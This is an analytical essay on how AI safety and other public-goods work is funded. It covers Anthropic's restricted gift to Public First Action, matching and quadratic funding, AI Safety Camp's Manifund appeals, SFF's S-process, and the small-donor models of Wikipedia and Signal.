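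Anthropic revealed the limit only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic's announcement had been vague about election spending, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected press reports. An Anthropic spokesperson said the gift was meant to educate the public about AI policy and promote responsible AI.

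The mistake probably helped Public First Action. Its main opponent, a super PAC called Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million from donors who included Brockman, his wife and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Even before anyone spent any money, Anthropic's apparent support for the other side gave politicians more reason to think that someone would defend them if they voted for regulation, and gave other donors more reason to join in.

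Transformer concluded that the group might be a "paper tiger", but the group's fundraising then grew quickly. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that former congressman Brad Carson, one of its leaders, put its cash at more than $50 million in April. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that it had raised over $80 million in total by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days. At least $60 million therefore came from donors other than Anthropic.

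Anthropic's restriction also has less effect than it seems to. Although Public First Action can't spend Anthropic's gift on federal elections, the gift could let it spend up to $10 million more of other donors' money on elections. Under tax rules, a 501(c)(4) group can't make election campaigning its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money that way. That limit would be just under $40 million with the group's full $80 million, and just under $30 million with only the other donors' $60 million. Transformer warned that the group might have to stay well below half, in which case the effect would be smaller.

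The boundary between education and campaigning is also unclear. In its advertisements, Public First Action said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It did not tell anyone how to vote, so tax officials might not count the advertisements as campaigning.

Three super PACs work with Public First Action, one for each party and one for both. A super PAC must name its donors, but when an advocacy group donates, the public sees only the group's name. Transformer calculated from official filings, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs this way. Because of the restriction, none of it could be Anthropic's.

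| Subject | What the public could find out | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gift | The donor and the amount | The ban on election use, until Transformer asked |
| The super PACs' money | Six individual donors, and at least $5.5 million from Public First Action | Who gave Public First Action the $5.5 million |
| Money available for elections | More than $80 million raised in total | How much of it other donors had restricted |

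The six named donors included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that he wanted to counter the AI industry's political spending, and that using an advocacy group to keep some donors anonymous seemed "pretty standard". The practice is standard in Washington, but Public First Action lists accountability and transparency first among its AI policies. Leading the Future was more transparent, because its super PAC named all its donors. It also funds an advocacy group that doesn't name its donors, but that group is not its main way of influencing elections.

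A donor who wanted to influence the elections could have avoided some of the uncertainty by giving directly to a super PAC, as Cohen did. Someone who gave to Public First Action because Anthropic seemed to be sharing the cost of campaign advertisements could not have learned from the announcement or the press whether it was. Anthropic could have made this clear in one sentence when it made the gift. Public First Action could also publish, without naming anyone, how much of its money it is free to spend on elections, but its spokesperson did not give Transformer that figure when asked.

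## How matching, quadratic funding and regranting combine small gifts

Open-source software and warnings about AI are hard to fund because people benefit from them whether or not they pay. Each person does best if somebody else pays, so together they may pay far too little. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Suppose 100 companies use the same free program, and every dollar spent on maintaining it saves each company five cents. That dollar saves the group $5, but the company that spends it gets back only five cents. If each company considers only its own savings, none will pay, even though each would gain if they all did.

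### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL, a free encryption library used across the web, closely resembled this example. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, possibly including passwords. ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) reported that the foundation supporting OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. The foundation relied on support contracts and consulting, and in five years its annual income had never exceeded $1 million.

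ACM Queue estimated that a donation budget of that size pays for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code. The foundation's president, Steve Marquess, told LinuxInsider that most of the developers were volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere. He wanted at least half a dozen full-time employees and had one, according to IT Pro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Consulting work kept the project going, but customers paid for what they needed themselves, and no one in particular needed an outsider to review old code.

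Small donors responded first, giving $9,000 within about a week. Marquess wrote, in a post quoted by eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?*, that this was nowhere near enough even if the gifts kept coming at the same rate, which he did not expect. The larger sums came from companies that had been using OpenSSL for free. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon agreed to give $300,000 each over three years, according to a post carried by LXer. That is $700,000 a year in total, or 350 times the old donations, though the money went to a shared fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, that also supported other neglected projects. The fund paid two of OpenSSL's main developers and made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*.

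OpenSSL now has two sister organisations. One takes donations and sponsorship, and the other sells support contracts, which include security fixes for old versions that no longer get public updates. Restricting a benefit to paying customers is the most reliable way to prevent free riding, but it doesn't suit an AI safety organisation whose work is useful only if everyone can read it.

The seven companies could reach an agreement because there were few of them and each could see whether the others paid. Thousands of people who have never met can't, so they need a rule that links their gifts.

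### What a matching gift changes

A matching gift adds money to each dollar a small donor gives. In the example of the 100 companies, a company would pay only if its dollar led to at least $20 of maintenance. That would take a 19:1 match, which nobody offers. But most small donors already give more than self-interest would justify, partly because giving is satisfying in itself, so a match only has to persuade them to give somewhat more.

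Dean Karlan and John List measured how much matching increases donations in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). They sent letters to about 50,000 people who had previously given to an American political non-profit. A third of them, chosen at random, received an ordinary appeal. The rest read that another donor would match their gifts at a rate of 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1, up to a limit. The match raised the share who gave from 1.8% to 2.2% and the income per letter from 81.3 cents to 96.7 cents, or 19%. The 2:1 and 3:1 matches did no better than the 1:1 match.

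The amount a match adds to total giving depends heavily on what the large donor would have done otherwise. For every 10,000 letters, small donors gave $8,130 without a match and $9,670 with one. At a 1:1 match, the large donor adds another $9,670.

| What the large donor would have done without the match | Total without the match | Total with the match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the $9,670 anyway | $17,800 | $19,340 | $1,540 |
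| Given nothing to this charity | $8,130 | $19,340 | $11,210 |

In the first case, a match adds about 9% to the charity's income. The promise to "double your donation" is largely false, because the charity would have received most of the matching money anyway. In the second, the match more than doubles the charity's income, but it leaves the large donor with less money for other uses.

Few charities tell their donors which case applies, but AI Safety Camp did. The camp is an online programme in which teams of newcomers spend three months on a research project. SFF promised to match gifts to it 1:1, up to $110,000, and the camp told donors that without their gifts SFF would hold the money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. The match therefore brought the camp extra money, but its value to the field was the difference in value between funding the camp and funding whatever SFF would have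 chosen later, as with the implicit match described earlier.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced such pledges in its 2025 round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and has made similar offers to Lightcone and MIRI. The pledges let outside donors decide how much of SFF's money a group gets. SFF would count a gift to the camp only after confirming it with the donor by email, so anyone who wanted to stay unknown to SFF could not trigger the match.

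A large donor who means to give in any case may do better to announce the gift than to offer it as a match. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul (2011), in *Matched fundraising*, wrote to people who had bought tickets at an opera house in Munich, asking for gifts to a project for disadvantaged children. Among those who gave, the average gift was €74 after an ordinary letter, €132 after a letter saying that someone had already donated €60,000, and €92 after a letter offering to use that person's money to match gifts 1:1. Some donors seem to have decided how much the project should receive and let the match pay part of it. Opera-goers in Munich may not resemble people who give to AI safety, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a match works better than an announced gift.

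### Pledges that depend on other people's pledges

A small donor also risks paying for something that never happens. If a training programme needs $20,000 to run and raises only $6,000, the organiser may spend that money on an attempt that fails. A conditional pledge removes this risk. The organiser names a minimum and a deadline, donors promise sums, and nobody pays unless the promises reach the minimum in time.

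Manifund's website works this way. *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, an appeal written by Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, set a minimum of $20,000 and told donors they would get their money back if it fell short. Donors can also add their own conditions. In the camp's previous appeal, a donor called Jason offered $500 on the condition that other people together offered about $15,000. He wondered why better-informed funders were not supporting the camp, and reasoned that this would matter less if others put up that much.

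The refund makes it safe to pledge, but a donor who expects the appeal to reach its minimum anyway can still keep the $500 and let others pay. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution he called a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises to pay every pledger a small bonus if the appeal fails. Suppose 40 people must each pledge $500, and the bonus is $25. A person who thinks the others will fall short should pledge, because that earns $25. A person who expects exactly 39 others to pledge should also pledge if the programme is worth more than $500 to them. However, the organiser needs enough money to pay the bonuses if the appeal fails, and few struggling non-profits have it.

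A low minimum also weakens this protection. The lowest target for the camp's eleventh edition was $15,000, which would have supported ten projects but not a full programme. An organiser can move the deadline too. During the appeal for the tenth edition, the camp asked Manifund for two more weeks so that the pledges would not lapse. Donors who wanted the camp to survive probably didn't mind, but someone counting on getting their money back by the deadline to give to another cause might have.

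### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, whose gifts helped to pay for MIRI and FLI, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl went further in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). They designed a match that grows with the number of donors. Take the square root of each gift, add the roots, and square the sum:

project's total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the gifts. A sponsor pays the difference between this total and what the donors gave. If a hundred people give $10 each, the roots add up to 100 × 3.162 = 316.2, and the square of that is $100,000. The donors gave $1,000 and the sponsor adds $99,000. If one person gives $1,000, the formula returns $1,000 and the sponsor adds nothing.

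These numbers follow from the free-rider problem. If the square roots of all the gifts add up to S, one more dollar from a person who has given c dollars raises the project's total by S/√c dollars. For each of the hundred people who gave $10, that is 316.2/3.162, or $100. Each of them will therefore keep giving until an extra dollar spent on the project is worth only one cent to them. At that point an extra dollar is worth $1 to the whole group, and spending more would cost more than it is worth. The same is true when gifts differ in size, because each donor stops when an extra dollar is worth √c/S dollars to them, and these fractions always add up to one. A lone donor gets no match because the donor isn't ignoring a benefit to anyone else.

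This result needs a sponsor with unlimited money. In practice the sponsor fixes a pool and scales every match down to fit. In the following example, the formula gives $108,000 in matching funds, but the pool holds $10,800, a tenth of that.

| Project | Gifts | Match under the full formula | Match from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of $10 | $99,000 | $9,900 |
| B | 10 of $100 | $9,000 | $900 |
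| C | 1 of $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

When the matching pool is fixed, a new gift moves part of the match from one project to another without increasing the total the sponsor pays. A donor who gives $10 to project A is therefore mostly helping to decide where the sponsor's money goes.

That creates an incentive to fake votes. If the donor to project C opens 100 accounts and gives $10 from each, C has the same claim on the pool as A. After the claims are scaled down again, A and C each get about $5,165 and B gets $470. The $1,000 gift, which had earned no match, now earns about five times its size, nearly all of it taken from project A. Collusion works similarly but uses real people, so an identity check won't catch it. A project can quietly repay a hundred friends for their $10 gifts, or the leaders of ten projects can agree to support each other.

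Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software connected with the Ethereum blockchain, has the longest record with this method. In its first round, in early 2019, 132 people gave about $13,000, and a pool of $25,000 topped this up. By its own count it has since distributed more than $50 million. Fake accounts became a constant problem as the pools grew. Gitcoin began asking donors for evidence that they were real people, such as established accounts on other services, and later reduced the match when the same group of donors kept supporting the same projects. This second defence can also reduce the match for honest donors, such as former participants in a training programme who all give to it out of gratitude, because their pattern of giving closely resembles collusion.

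Small donors contribute very little of the matching pool. Gitcoin's pool has come mostly from the Ethereum Foundation, cryptocurrency companies and people who grew rich from the industry. In the example, if one sponsor fills the pool, project A gets $9,900 of its $10,900 from that sponsor. Its largest-donor share is 91% and its effective number of donors is 1.2, although a hundred people chose it. If the sponsor stops funding the pool, project A gets only the $1,000 from those hundred donors.

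It is also unclear whether donors respond to the formula as its designers assumed. Karlan and List's donors responded no differently to a 3:1 match than to a 1:1 match, so donors in a quadratic funding round may not notice whether their last dollar brings a project $100 or $10. If so, quadratic funding would still reward popular projects, but it would not lead donors to give the right amount. Popularity is also a doubtful guide to research that few people can assess, and donors have usually relied on experts to judge such work.

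### Funds and regrantors

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years the obvious choice for small donors who wanted an expert to decide where their money went. It was one of several pooled funds run by EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation within effective altruism. A handful of mostly part-time managers read the applications, and the fund used the pooled donations to make grants to individuals and young organisations that were often too small for Open Philanthropy. In 2019 and 2020 it ran three rounds a year, each with about 50 applications, and granted roughly $1.35 million a year, as a former chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

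The fund had closer ties to Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, than its donors may have realised. By 2023 its chair also worked at Open Philanthropy, which had given money to EA Funds. *EA Funds organisational update* describes how the two organisations then tried to separate. The chair planned to step down, and Open Philanthropy promised to match gifts to the fund to help it become more independent. By December 2023 donors had used up the $3.5 million match, which was more than two and a half times what the fund had previously given away in a year.

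In August 2026, the LTFF's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back, and that they would close the fund because its donors had trusted them in particular. EA Funds replaced it with the *Transformative AI Fund*, which has full-time staff and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund's founders are betting that a great deal of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations ready to use it.

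Small donors lost both a familiar name and the outside evaluation that most of them had relied on to judge the fund's managers. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, evaluates funds for such donors. It explained in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its evaluation of the old fund can't be carried over to the new one, which has a different team and scope. Longview is closing its own fund for the same kind of donor. A person with $500 can still give to the Transformative AI Fund, but for now has to judge its managers without that help.

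Regranting, which the FTX Future Fund used on a large scale, instead divides funding decisions among several regrantors. On Manifund, each regrantor can approve a project without asking the others, the proposals and reasons are public, and money can reach a project within days. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, including some not made through regrantors, for a total of about $6 million and an average of around $26,000. An applicant rejected by one regrantor can try another, but if the donor funding the regrantors stops giving, they all stop at once, as happened with the FTX fund.

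### How SFF combines several judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the most elaborate method, called the S-process. Evaluators called "recommenders" each study the applications and state how valuable further dollars would be to each applicant. The first $100,000 might be worth a lot because it keeps an organisation open, the next $100,000 less, and a third almost nothing. The recommenders compare notes and revise their figures. The funder then states how much it values letting each recommender direct another dollar. A computer program uses these figures to simulate handing out the money bit by bit (*SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*).

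An example shows why this differs from a committee that averages its members' scores. Suppose two recommenders, whom the funder trusts equally, have $400,000 between them. The table gives the value each puts on an applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, then 5 | 0, then 0 | 5, then 2.5 |
| Y | 4, then 3 | 4, then 3 | 4, then 3 |
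| Z | 0, then 0 | 10, then 5 | 5, then 2.5 |

A committee that followed the averages would give $100,000 each to X and Z and $200,000 to Y, which both recommenders find acceptable but neither loves. Under SFF's method, each recommender directs $200,000. The first gives it all to X and the second to Z, so Y gets nothing. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody likes a little.

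For applicants this is a welcome change from a funder with a single opinion. An organisation can still get a grant if one recommender admires it, even if ten others dislike it. A recommender with a conflict of interest can't fund the organisation concerned, but the others can.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021) lists six recommenders and two funders, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. In 2025 SFF had twelve recommenders, but Tallinn was the only funder and provided the whole $34.92 million. A funder also decides how much weight each recommender gets, and may make grants that the process did not endorse. Having twelve recommenders instead of one therefore does not protect an applicant if Tallinn changes his mind.

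SFF again published a list of what its recommenders would have done with more money, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025). Anyone can use the list, including small donors who put no money into SFF and could never pay twelve evaluators themselves. Donors who follow it diversify an organisation's income but add no new judgement about what to fund.

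Several funders can rely on the same person's judgement. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, the camp's appeal of December 2023, reported that one person had evaluated it for both SFF and the LTFF, which each turned it down. According to the appeal, he was too busy to look closely and guessed that most of the camp's projects did not interest him much.

### AI Safety Camp's public appeals

The camp had little other money. After FTX collapsed, it froze $255,000 of grants paid for with FTX money, in case the lawyers demanded it back. In June 2023 it had to freeze a year's salary for its three staff. One left, and the other two, Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition unpaid for about 130 participants.

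It thought it did not fit Open Philanthropy's programmes and had never made a full application, though it had made a brief request to replace the FTX money, which failed. The organisers had heard that another group had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and they were unwilling to do the same. Ellen had also publicly attacked the funder for supporting AI companies. He stood by the criticism but admitted that its tone might not have helped.

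So they turned to the public. One former participant gave €5,000, and five other people pledged $7,000 through Manifund. On 24 January 2024, Ellen posted an appeal called *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The five people would get their $7,000 back unless donors pledged another $21,000. Donors pledged the money, and two more Manifund appeals followed. Ellen's account page lists every gift, but not who gave it. The effective numbers below treat each gift as coming from a different donor, which slightly overstates them because some people gave twice.

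| Edition | Gifts | Total | Largest gift | Its share | Effective number of donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 35 | $68,463 | $15,000 (two of them) | 22% | 8.1 |
| Eleventh | 25 | $45,185 | $20,000 | 44% | 3.5 |
| Twelfth | 5 | $40,290 | $40,000 | 99% | 1.0 |

Small gifts alone would not have met the minimum in any of the three appeals. The minimum for the tenth edition was $28,000. Its first 17 gifts totalled $48,257, but two of them were for $15,000 each, and the other 15 came to $18,257. For the eleventh edition, 17 people gave a total of $7,980 towards a minimum of $15,000. Two others gave $12,020 and $20,000, which brought the total to exactly $40,000, the amount the camp had said a proper edition would cost. The donor who gave $12,020 probably chose that amount to reach the total.

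The smaller donors may still have helped to persuade the larger ones. Many were former participants who explained under the appeal what the camp had done for them, and a wealthy stranger could learn more from two dozen such comments than from the organisers' own claims. Lucius Bushnaq, who gave $5,500 to the eleventh edition, thought the usual funders had underrated the camp since it began. Others took those funders' absence as a warning. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 to signal support but hesitated to give more, partly because he could not understand why nobody else was keen. Oliver Habryka, who had considered the camp for the LTFF, had publicly given one reason, which was that he was excited by only a small fraction of its project leaders.

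The camp commissioned a study from Arb Research, which estimated the cost of one new AI safety researcher at between $12,000 and $30,000. This did not settle the argument. A sceptic objected that the camp had paid for the study, and that counting researchers doesn't measure how good their research is.

Appeals of this kind also lose their effect when repeated. One reader told the organisers that they could announce the last camp only so many times. The same reader thought the headline goal of $300,000 for the eleventh edition made a $50 gift look pointless, when $15,000 was enough to keep the organisers at work. The camp had reason to ask for more, since the tenth edition had cost $189,000, including $110,000 for salaries and $76,000 for stipends. Ellen told donors that he would rather have stability. He said the camp had run its two weakest editions on very little money, though exhaustion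 and the pandemic had also contributed to their weakness.

Part of the camp's trouble came from the Good Ventures cuts, although it had never been a grantee. SFF had given the camp $30,000 through its small early grants in 2024, but no main grant followed. According to feedback reported by Ellen in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, about 100 projects were competing for SFF's money, which had become scarcer after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationality community.

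The organisers were free to choose their projects with the money they did receive. Ellen wants to stop the development of advanced AI, which he thinks nobody can make safe, and about one project in six in the 2024 and 2025 editions served that aim. The number of such projects doubled to ten for the next edition. Donors who gave at least $5,000 could ask the camp to spend their money on a particular area. Smaller donors, including any who preferred technical research, could not, because their gifts would not justify the administration. Two donors gave a total of $15,000 for work on stopping or pausing AI.

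By the twelfth edition, the camp was again getting most of its money from one donor. SFF's 2025 round awarded it $90,000 outright plus a match of up to $110,000, all from Tallinn, according to Longterm Wiki. Three donors gave a total of $20,000 through another website, and a single gift of $40,000 was enough to meet Manifund's minimum. If SFF matched all of this, Tallinn supplied about $150,000 of $210,000, or 71%. Four more people gave a total of $290 to the Manifund appeal.

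## How Wikipedia and Signal raise money from small donors

AI Safety Camp's most popular appeal on Manifund drew 35 gifts. Wikipedia has about 8 million donors a year, and their average gift is around $11. No other technology non-profit has tried raising small gifts on anything like this scale. The private messaging app Signal started with a huge loan from one rich man and has since been trying to persuade its users to fund it instead.

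### What Wikipedia's readers pay for

The Wikimedia Foundation, an American charity, runs Wikipedia's servers and collects the donations. Its revenue was $205.4 million for the filing year 2025, according to Impala, a database that summarises tax filings automatically. Eight million gifts of $11 would come to only $88 million. Many donors must therefore give more than once a year, and larger gifts and other income must supply much of the rest. Fundraising cost about 11.5 cents for each dollar of contributions.

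The largest gift that Impala lists for 2025 is $8.3 million, or 4% of revenue, from the Wikimedia Endowment, a separate charity that invests money for Wikipedia's long-term future. When no donor gives more than 4%, the effective number of donors is at least about 25, compared with at most 8 for Lightcone. It would be around 600 if every other donor gave a small sum.

The Foundation has also built up substantial savings. Its audited accounts show that its cash and investments rose from $232.2 million in June 2022 to $251.3 million in June 2023 (Wikimedia Foundation, 2023) and $266.2 million in June 2024 (Wikimedia Foundation, 2024). The Foundation spent $147.7 million on its programmes in the year to June 2025, so its 2024 savings could have paid for about 21 months of them without new gifts, or roughly a year and a half if administration and fundraising are included. Its investments alone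 grew from $183 million in June 2024 to about $213 million in June 2025.

### How banners turn readers into donors

For a few weeks each year, the Foundation puts a banner above the articles and asks readers for money. A simple product gives the income from such an appeal:

income = people who see it × share who give × average gift

Wikipedia has long told readers in its banners that only about 2% of them donate. At $11 a gift, that is an average of 22 cents per reader. Almost everyone free-rides, but the site has so many readers that 22 cents each is enough to fund it.

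With the same response, an organisation with 50,000 readers would raise $11,000, which might not cover the staff time spent on the appeal. It would need about 9 million readers to raise the $2 million that Lightcone wanted for 2026. Lightcone can manage with a few hundred donors only because they give far more than $11 each.

The banner also costs almost nothing to deliver, because the Foundation owns the page and the reader is already looking at it. The charity in Karlan and List's experiment had to print and post letters, which brought in less than a dollar each on average, even though they went to past donors. An organisation with no audience has to pay to reach people, and strangers give less readily than past donors.

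A large audience also lets an organisation test and improve its appeal. Suppose one wording persuades 2.0% of readers to give and another persuades 2.2%. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, telling them apart reliably takes about 80,000 readers for each version. Wikipedia can run such a test in a morning, but a think tank whose reports attract 5,000 readers would have to guess which wording works better.

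Wikipedia's fundraising depends on people visiting the site, because people who get its facts from a search engine's summary or a chatbot never see the donation banner. Having eight million donors protects the Wikimedia Foundation if one of them gets angry and stops giving, but it offers little protection against a fall in traffic, which would affect them all at once.

### The 2022 dispute over the banners

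Fundraising banners raise more money when they make readers worry, and in 2022 Wikipedia's editors decided that the site's banners worried readers too much. The dispute began on 11 October, when a Twitter user complained that millions of dollars donated "to Wikipedia" had gone to grants for other causes. Kolbe (2022) reported in *Wikipedians question Wikimedia fundraising ethics after "somewhat-viral" tweet* that the complaint received well over 10,000 retweets.

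Two weeks later, volunteer editors opened a "request for comment" on the banners planned for December. Wikipedia's editors settle many disagreements this way, arguing on a public page, usually for about a month, before an experienced volunteer weighs the arguments and writes up the decision. The draft banners asked readers to support "Wikipedia's independence" and told them that "without reader contributions, we couldn't run Wikipedia the way we do". According to Slate's *The Huge Fight Behind Those Pop-Up Fundraising Banners on Wikipedia*, editors complained that this falsely implied the site was close to financial ruin, and several called it unethical.

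The sentence was literally true, since readers' gifts paid for most of the Foundation's work. But the Foundation had $232 million in cash and investments and was in no immediate danger, which readers couldn't learn from the banner.

On investment income alone, the Wikimedia Foundation could keep Wikipedia's servers running but would have very few people to repair the software, stop attacks or answer a lawsuit. Hosting costs only about $3.5 million a year, and a 4% return on $213 million of investments would pay for that more than twice over. Some critics therefore go further than the editors and say that the Foundation hardly needs donations at all. But its tax filing for the year to June 2025 reported $85.8 million of spending on technology, most of which plainly went on things other than hosting. The editors had the better case, because they objected only to how the Foundation asked for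 money.

On 24 November, the administrator Joe Roe closed the discussion. He found a "broad, near-unanimous" consensus that the banners should not run in their current form, according to *English Wikipedia editors* (2022) in The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write about the project.

The Foundation gave way within days. Its chief advancement officer, Lisa Seitz-Gruwell, told The Signpost (2022) that the decision had given "some clear direction" on the messages. Her team had set up a page for staff and volunteers to work on the wording together, and had posted five options that drew on the volunteers' comments. The arrangement seems to have lasted, as a later interview with the Foundation's head of fundraising in the same newspaper describes editors as helping to design and manage the campaign (Rasberry, 2024).

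### Why the volunteers succeeded where donors could not

A donor who disliked Wikipedia's fundraising banners in 2022 could have withheld an $11 donation. If 100,000 donors had done so, the Wikimedia Foundation would have lost $1.1 million, or about 0.5% of a year's revenue, and could easily have attributed the drop to chance. These donors don't know each other and have nowhere to meet.

The editors had a meeting place and a recognised way of reaching a decision, and several of them enjoyed reading the accounts. The Foundation controls the servers and could have run its banners despite their objections, but it would have started its December campaign in open conflict with the people who write the encyclopedia, whose unpaid work it was asking readers to support. Editors, unlike donors, also vote on candidates for some of the seats on the Foundation's board.

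Maryana Iskander, then the Foundation's chief executive, called such consultation "healthy democratic noise" in Slate's article. It protected donors, who got a more honest appeal without doing anything themselves. But the editors ruled only on the wording of the banners, not on the budget or the grants that had started the argument. Their interests can also differ from donors' interests, since an editor may want better editing tools while a reader who gave $11 may only want the site to work. So volunteers hold the Foundation to account far more effectively than donors do, but mainly on matters that volunteers care about.

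### Acton's loan to Signal

Brian Acton made his fortune when Facebook bought WhatsApp, which he had co-founded. In 2018 he and Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike, set up a foundation to run Signal, and Acton announced he was putting in $50 million. By the end of that year the foundation had received no donations and had liabilities of $105.0 million, according to *Signal Technology Foundation*, ProPublica's page of the foundation's tax filings.

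A year later the liabilities had dropped to $38.3 million, probably because of how accountants value interest-free loans and not because Acton had forgiven most of the debt. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, described his money to TIME as a "0% interest long term loan". A promise to repay $105 million decades from now, without interest, is worth much less than $105 million today, so accountants record only today's value as a debt and treat the difference as a gift.

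The figures fit this explanation closely. Siviq, a website that republishes tax filings, shows that at the end of 2023 Signal recorded $32.9 million in loans from its officers and directors and $72.4 million of net assets that donors had restricted. Take away $325,461 that other donors had promised but not yet paid, and the two add up to exactly $105 million. During 2024 the recorded loan grew by 2.66% although Signal had not borrowed any more, because repayment had come a year closer. At that rate,

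$32.9 million × 1.0266ᵗ = $105 million

when t is about 44 years. Signal therefore seems to owe Acton the full sum in around 2068.

### How much Signal's small donors cover

The filings that ProPublica and Siviq publish show how far donations have replaced the loan.

| Year | Gifts | Fees and royalties | Spending | Gifts as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0 | $0 | $5.1M | 0% |
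| 2019 | $17.6M | $0.2M | $13.5M | 130% |
| 2020 | $13.7M | $0.2M | $21.3M | 65% |
| 2021 | $9.9M | $2.3M | $33.1M | 30% |
| 2022 | $23.4M | $2.2M | $30.5M | 77% |
| 2023 | $22.7M | $11.5M | $35.8M | 63% |
| 2024 | $21.8M | $6.4M | $38.0M | 57% |

Signal most needed a rich backer in 2021. That January, WhatsApp changed its terms of service and millions of people switched to Signal. Spending rose by more than half that year while gifts fell, and Signal ran a deficit of $20.4 million. Signal has to pay phone companies to text new users a verification code when they sign up, and most of those users will never donate. An organisation funded only by small gifts might have had to turn people away. In December 2021 Signal added a way to donate inside the app, and the next year its gifts more than doubled.

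Whittaker and Lund (2023) reported in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* that Signal's infrastructure cost about $14 million a year, including $6 million for verification codes, and that its staff of about 50 cost $19 million. They expected Signal to need $50 million a year by 2025. It spent $38.0 million in 2024, but in April 2026 Whittaker put the yearly budget at about $50 million, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Signal залишиться вільним від ШІ та збереже фокус на безпечному приватному спілкуванні* (2026). Gifts at the 2024 level would cover 44% of that budget.

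The filings don't separate small gifts from large ones, so the small donors' share can only be estimated. Grantable's *Signal Technology Foundation*, which compiles grants reported in tax records, lists $6.4 million from 43 institutions between 2020 and 2025. The largest grant was $2 million from the Musk Foundation in 2021. The grants listed for 2024 total about $1.1 million. If all other gifts that year came from small donors, those donors covered 54% of Signal's spending.

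That figure is almost certainly too high. Impala's *SIGNAL TECHNOLOGY FOUNDATION* reports a grant of more than $11.2 million in 2024, about half of that year's gifts, without naming the source. Grantable's list includes no grant of that size. The money may have come from one very rich person through a donor-advised fund, or from a service that passes on thousands of ordinary gifts. If it came from one person, small donors covered at most about a quarter of spending. A chatbot wrote Impala's summary, so the grant needs confirming.

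Signal's income from gifts varied by less than $2 million between 2022 and 2024, while its fees and royalties fell by $5.2 million in 2024 alone. Its paying customers were therefore much less reliable than its small donors, though such donors are sometimes considered fickle.

### What Acton still controls

Signal passed the US public support test in 2024 with 90%, far above the one third it needed. The test counts gifts, so it excludes the $105 million that Acton lent Signal. If that loan were added to the $109 million in gifts that Signal recorded from 2018 to 2024, it would make up about half of the total.

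His control comes from the foundation's bylaws, which make him its "sole member". According to the filing on Siviq, he alone elects the directors and he can remove them. He also has a vote on changing the bylaws, selling the foundation's main assets or closing it down. He would keep these rights even if small donors paid every bill. His control doesn't come from the debt, because he can't easily use the loan as a threat if Signal need not repay him until the 2060s.

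In early 2023 Signal said that Acton and Whittaker would leave the board after an interim period, as Tweakers' *Oprichter Moxie Marlinspike vertrekt bij Signal* reported. The filing for 2024 still lists them both, and Acton is also the foundation's unpaid president, secretary, treasurer and chief executive. He would keep his power to choose the board even if he left it. Nothing in the filings suggests that he has overruled anyone, and Signal's users may be lucky to have him, but they would have no say over his successor.

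Signal could keep running for a while without new loans from Acton, because it had $27.2 million in cash and investments at the end of 2024.

| Situation after 2024 | Yearly shortfall | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Income and spending stay at 2024 levels | $8.6M | 38 months |
| Spending rises to $50M, income stays the same | $20.6M | 16 months |
| Spending stays the same, all income stops | $38.0M | 9 months |

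The second row is the most worrying, because Whittaker puts the budget at $50 million. She said this was enough for the team for now, which suggests that Signal has found more income since 2024 or is drawing down what is left of the loan. Signal could also shrink, but half its costs are salaries, and it would lose engineers who keep the other half down. Signal once needed nearly 600 servers, at more than $2 million a year, to help users find their friends without revealing their address books to Signal. The engineers' research reduced that to about ten servers.

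### What an AI safety organisation has in common with each

Wikipedia is the more independent of the two. The Foundation can offend any donor, though it has to stay on good terms with its editors. Signal can also offend any user or grantmaker, but Acton can remove its directors at will. Both have used their freedom to refuse things that a company's investors would demand. Wikipedia carries no advertising, and Whittaker told the audience in Berlin that donations let Signal do without flashy AI features.

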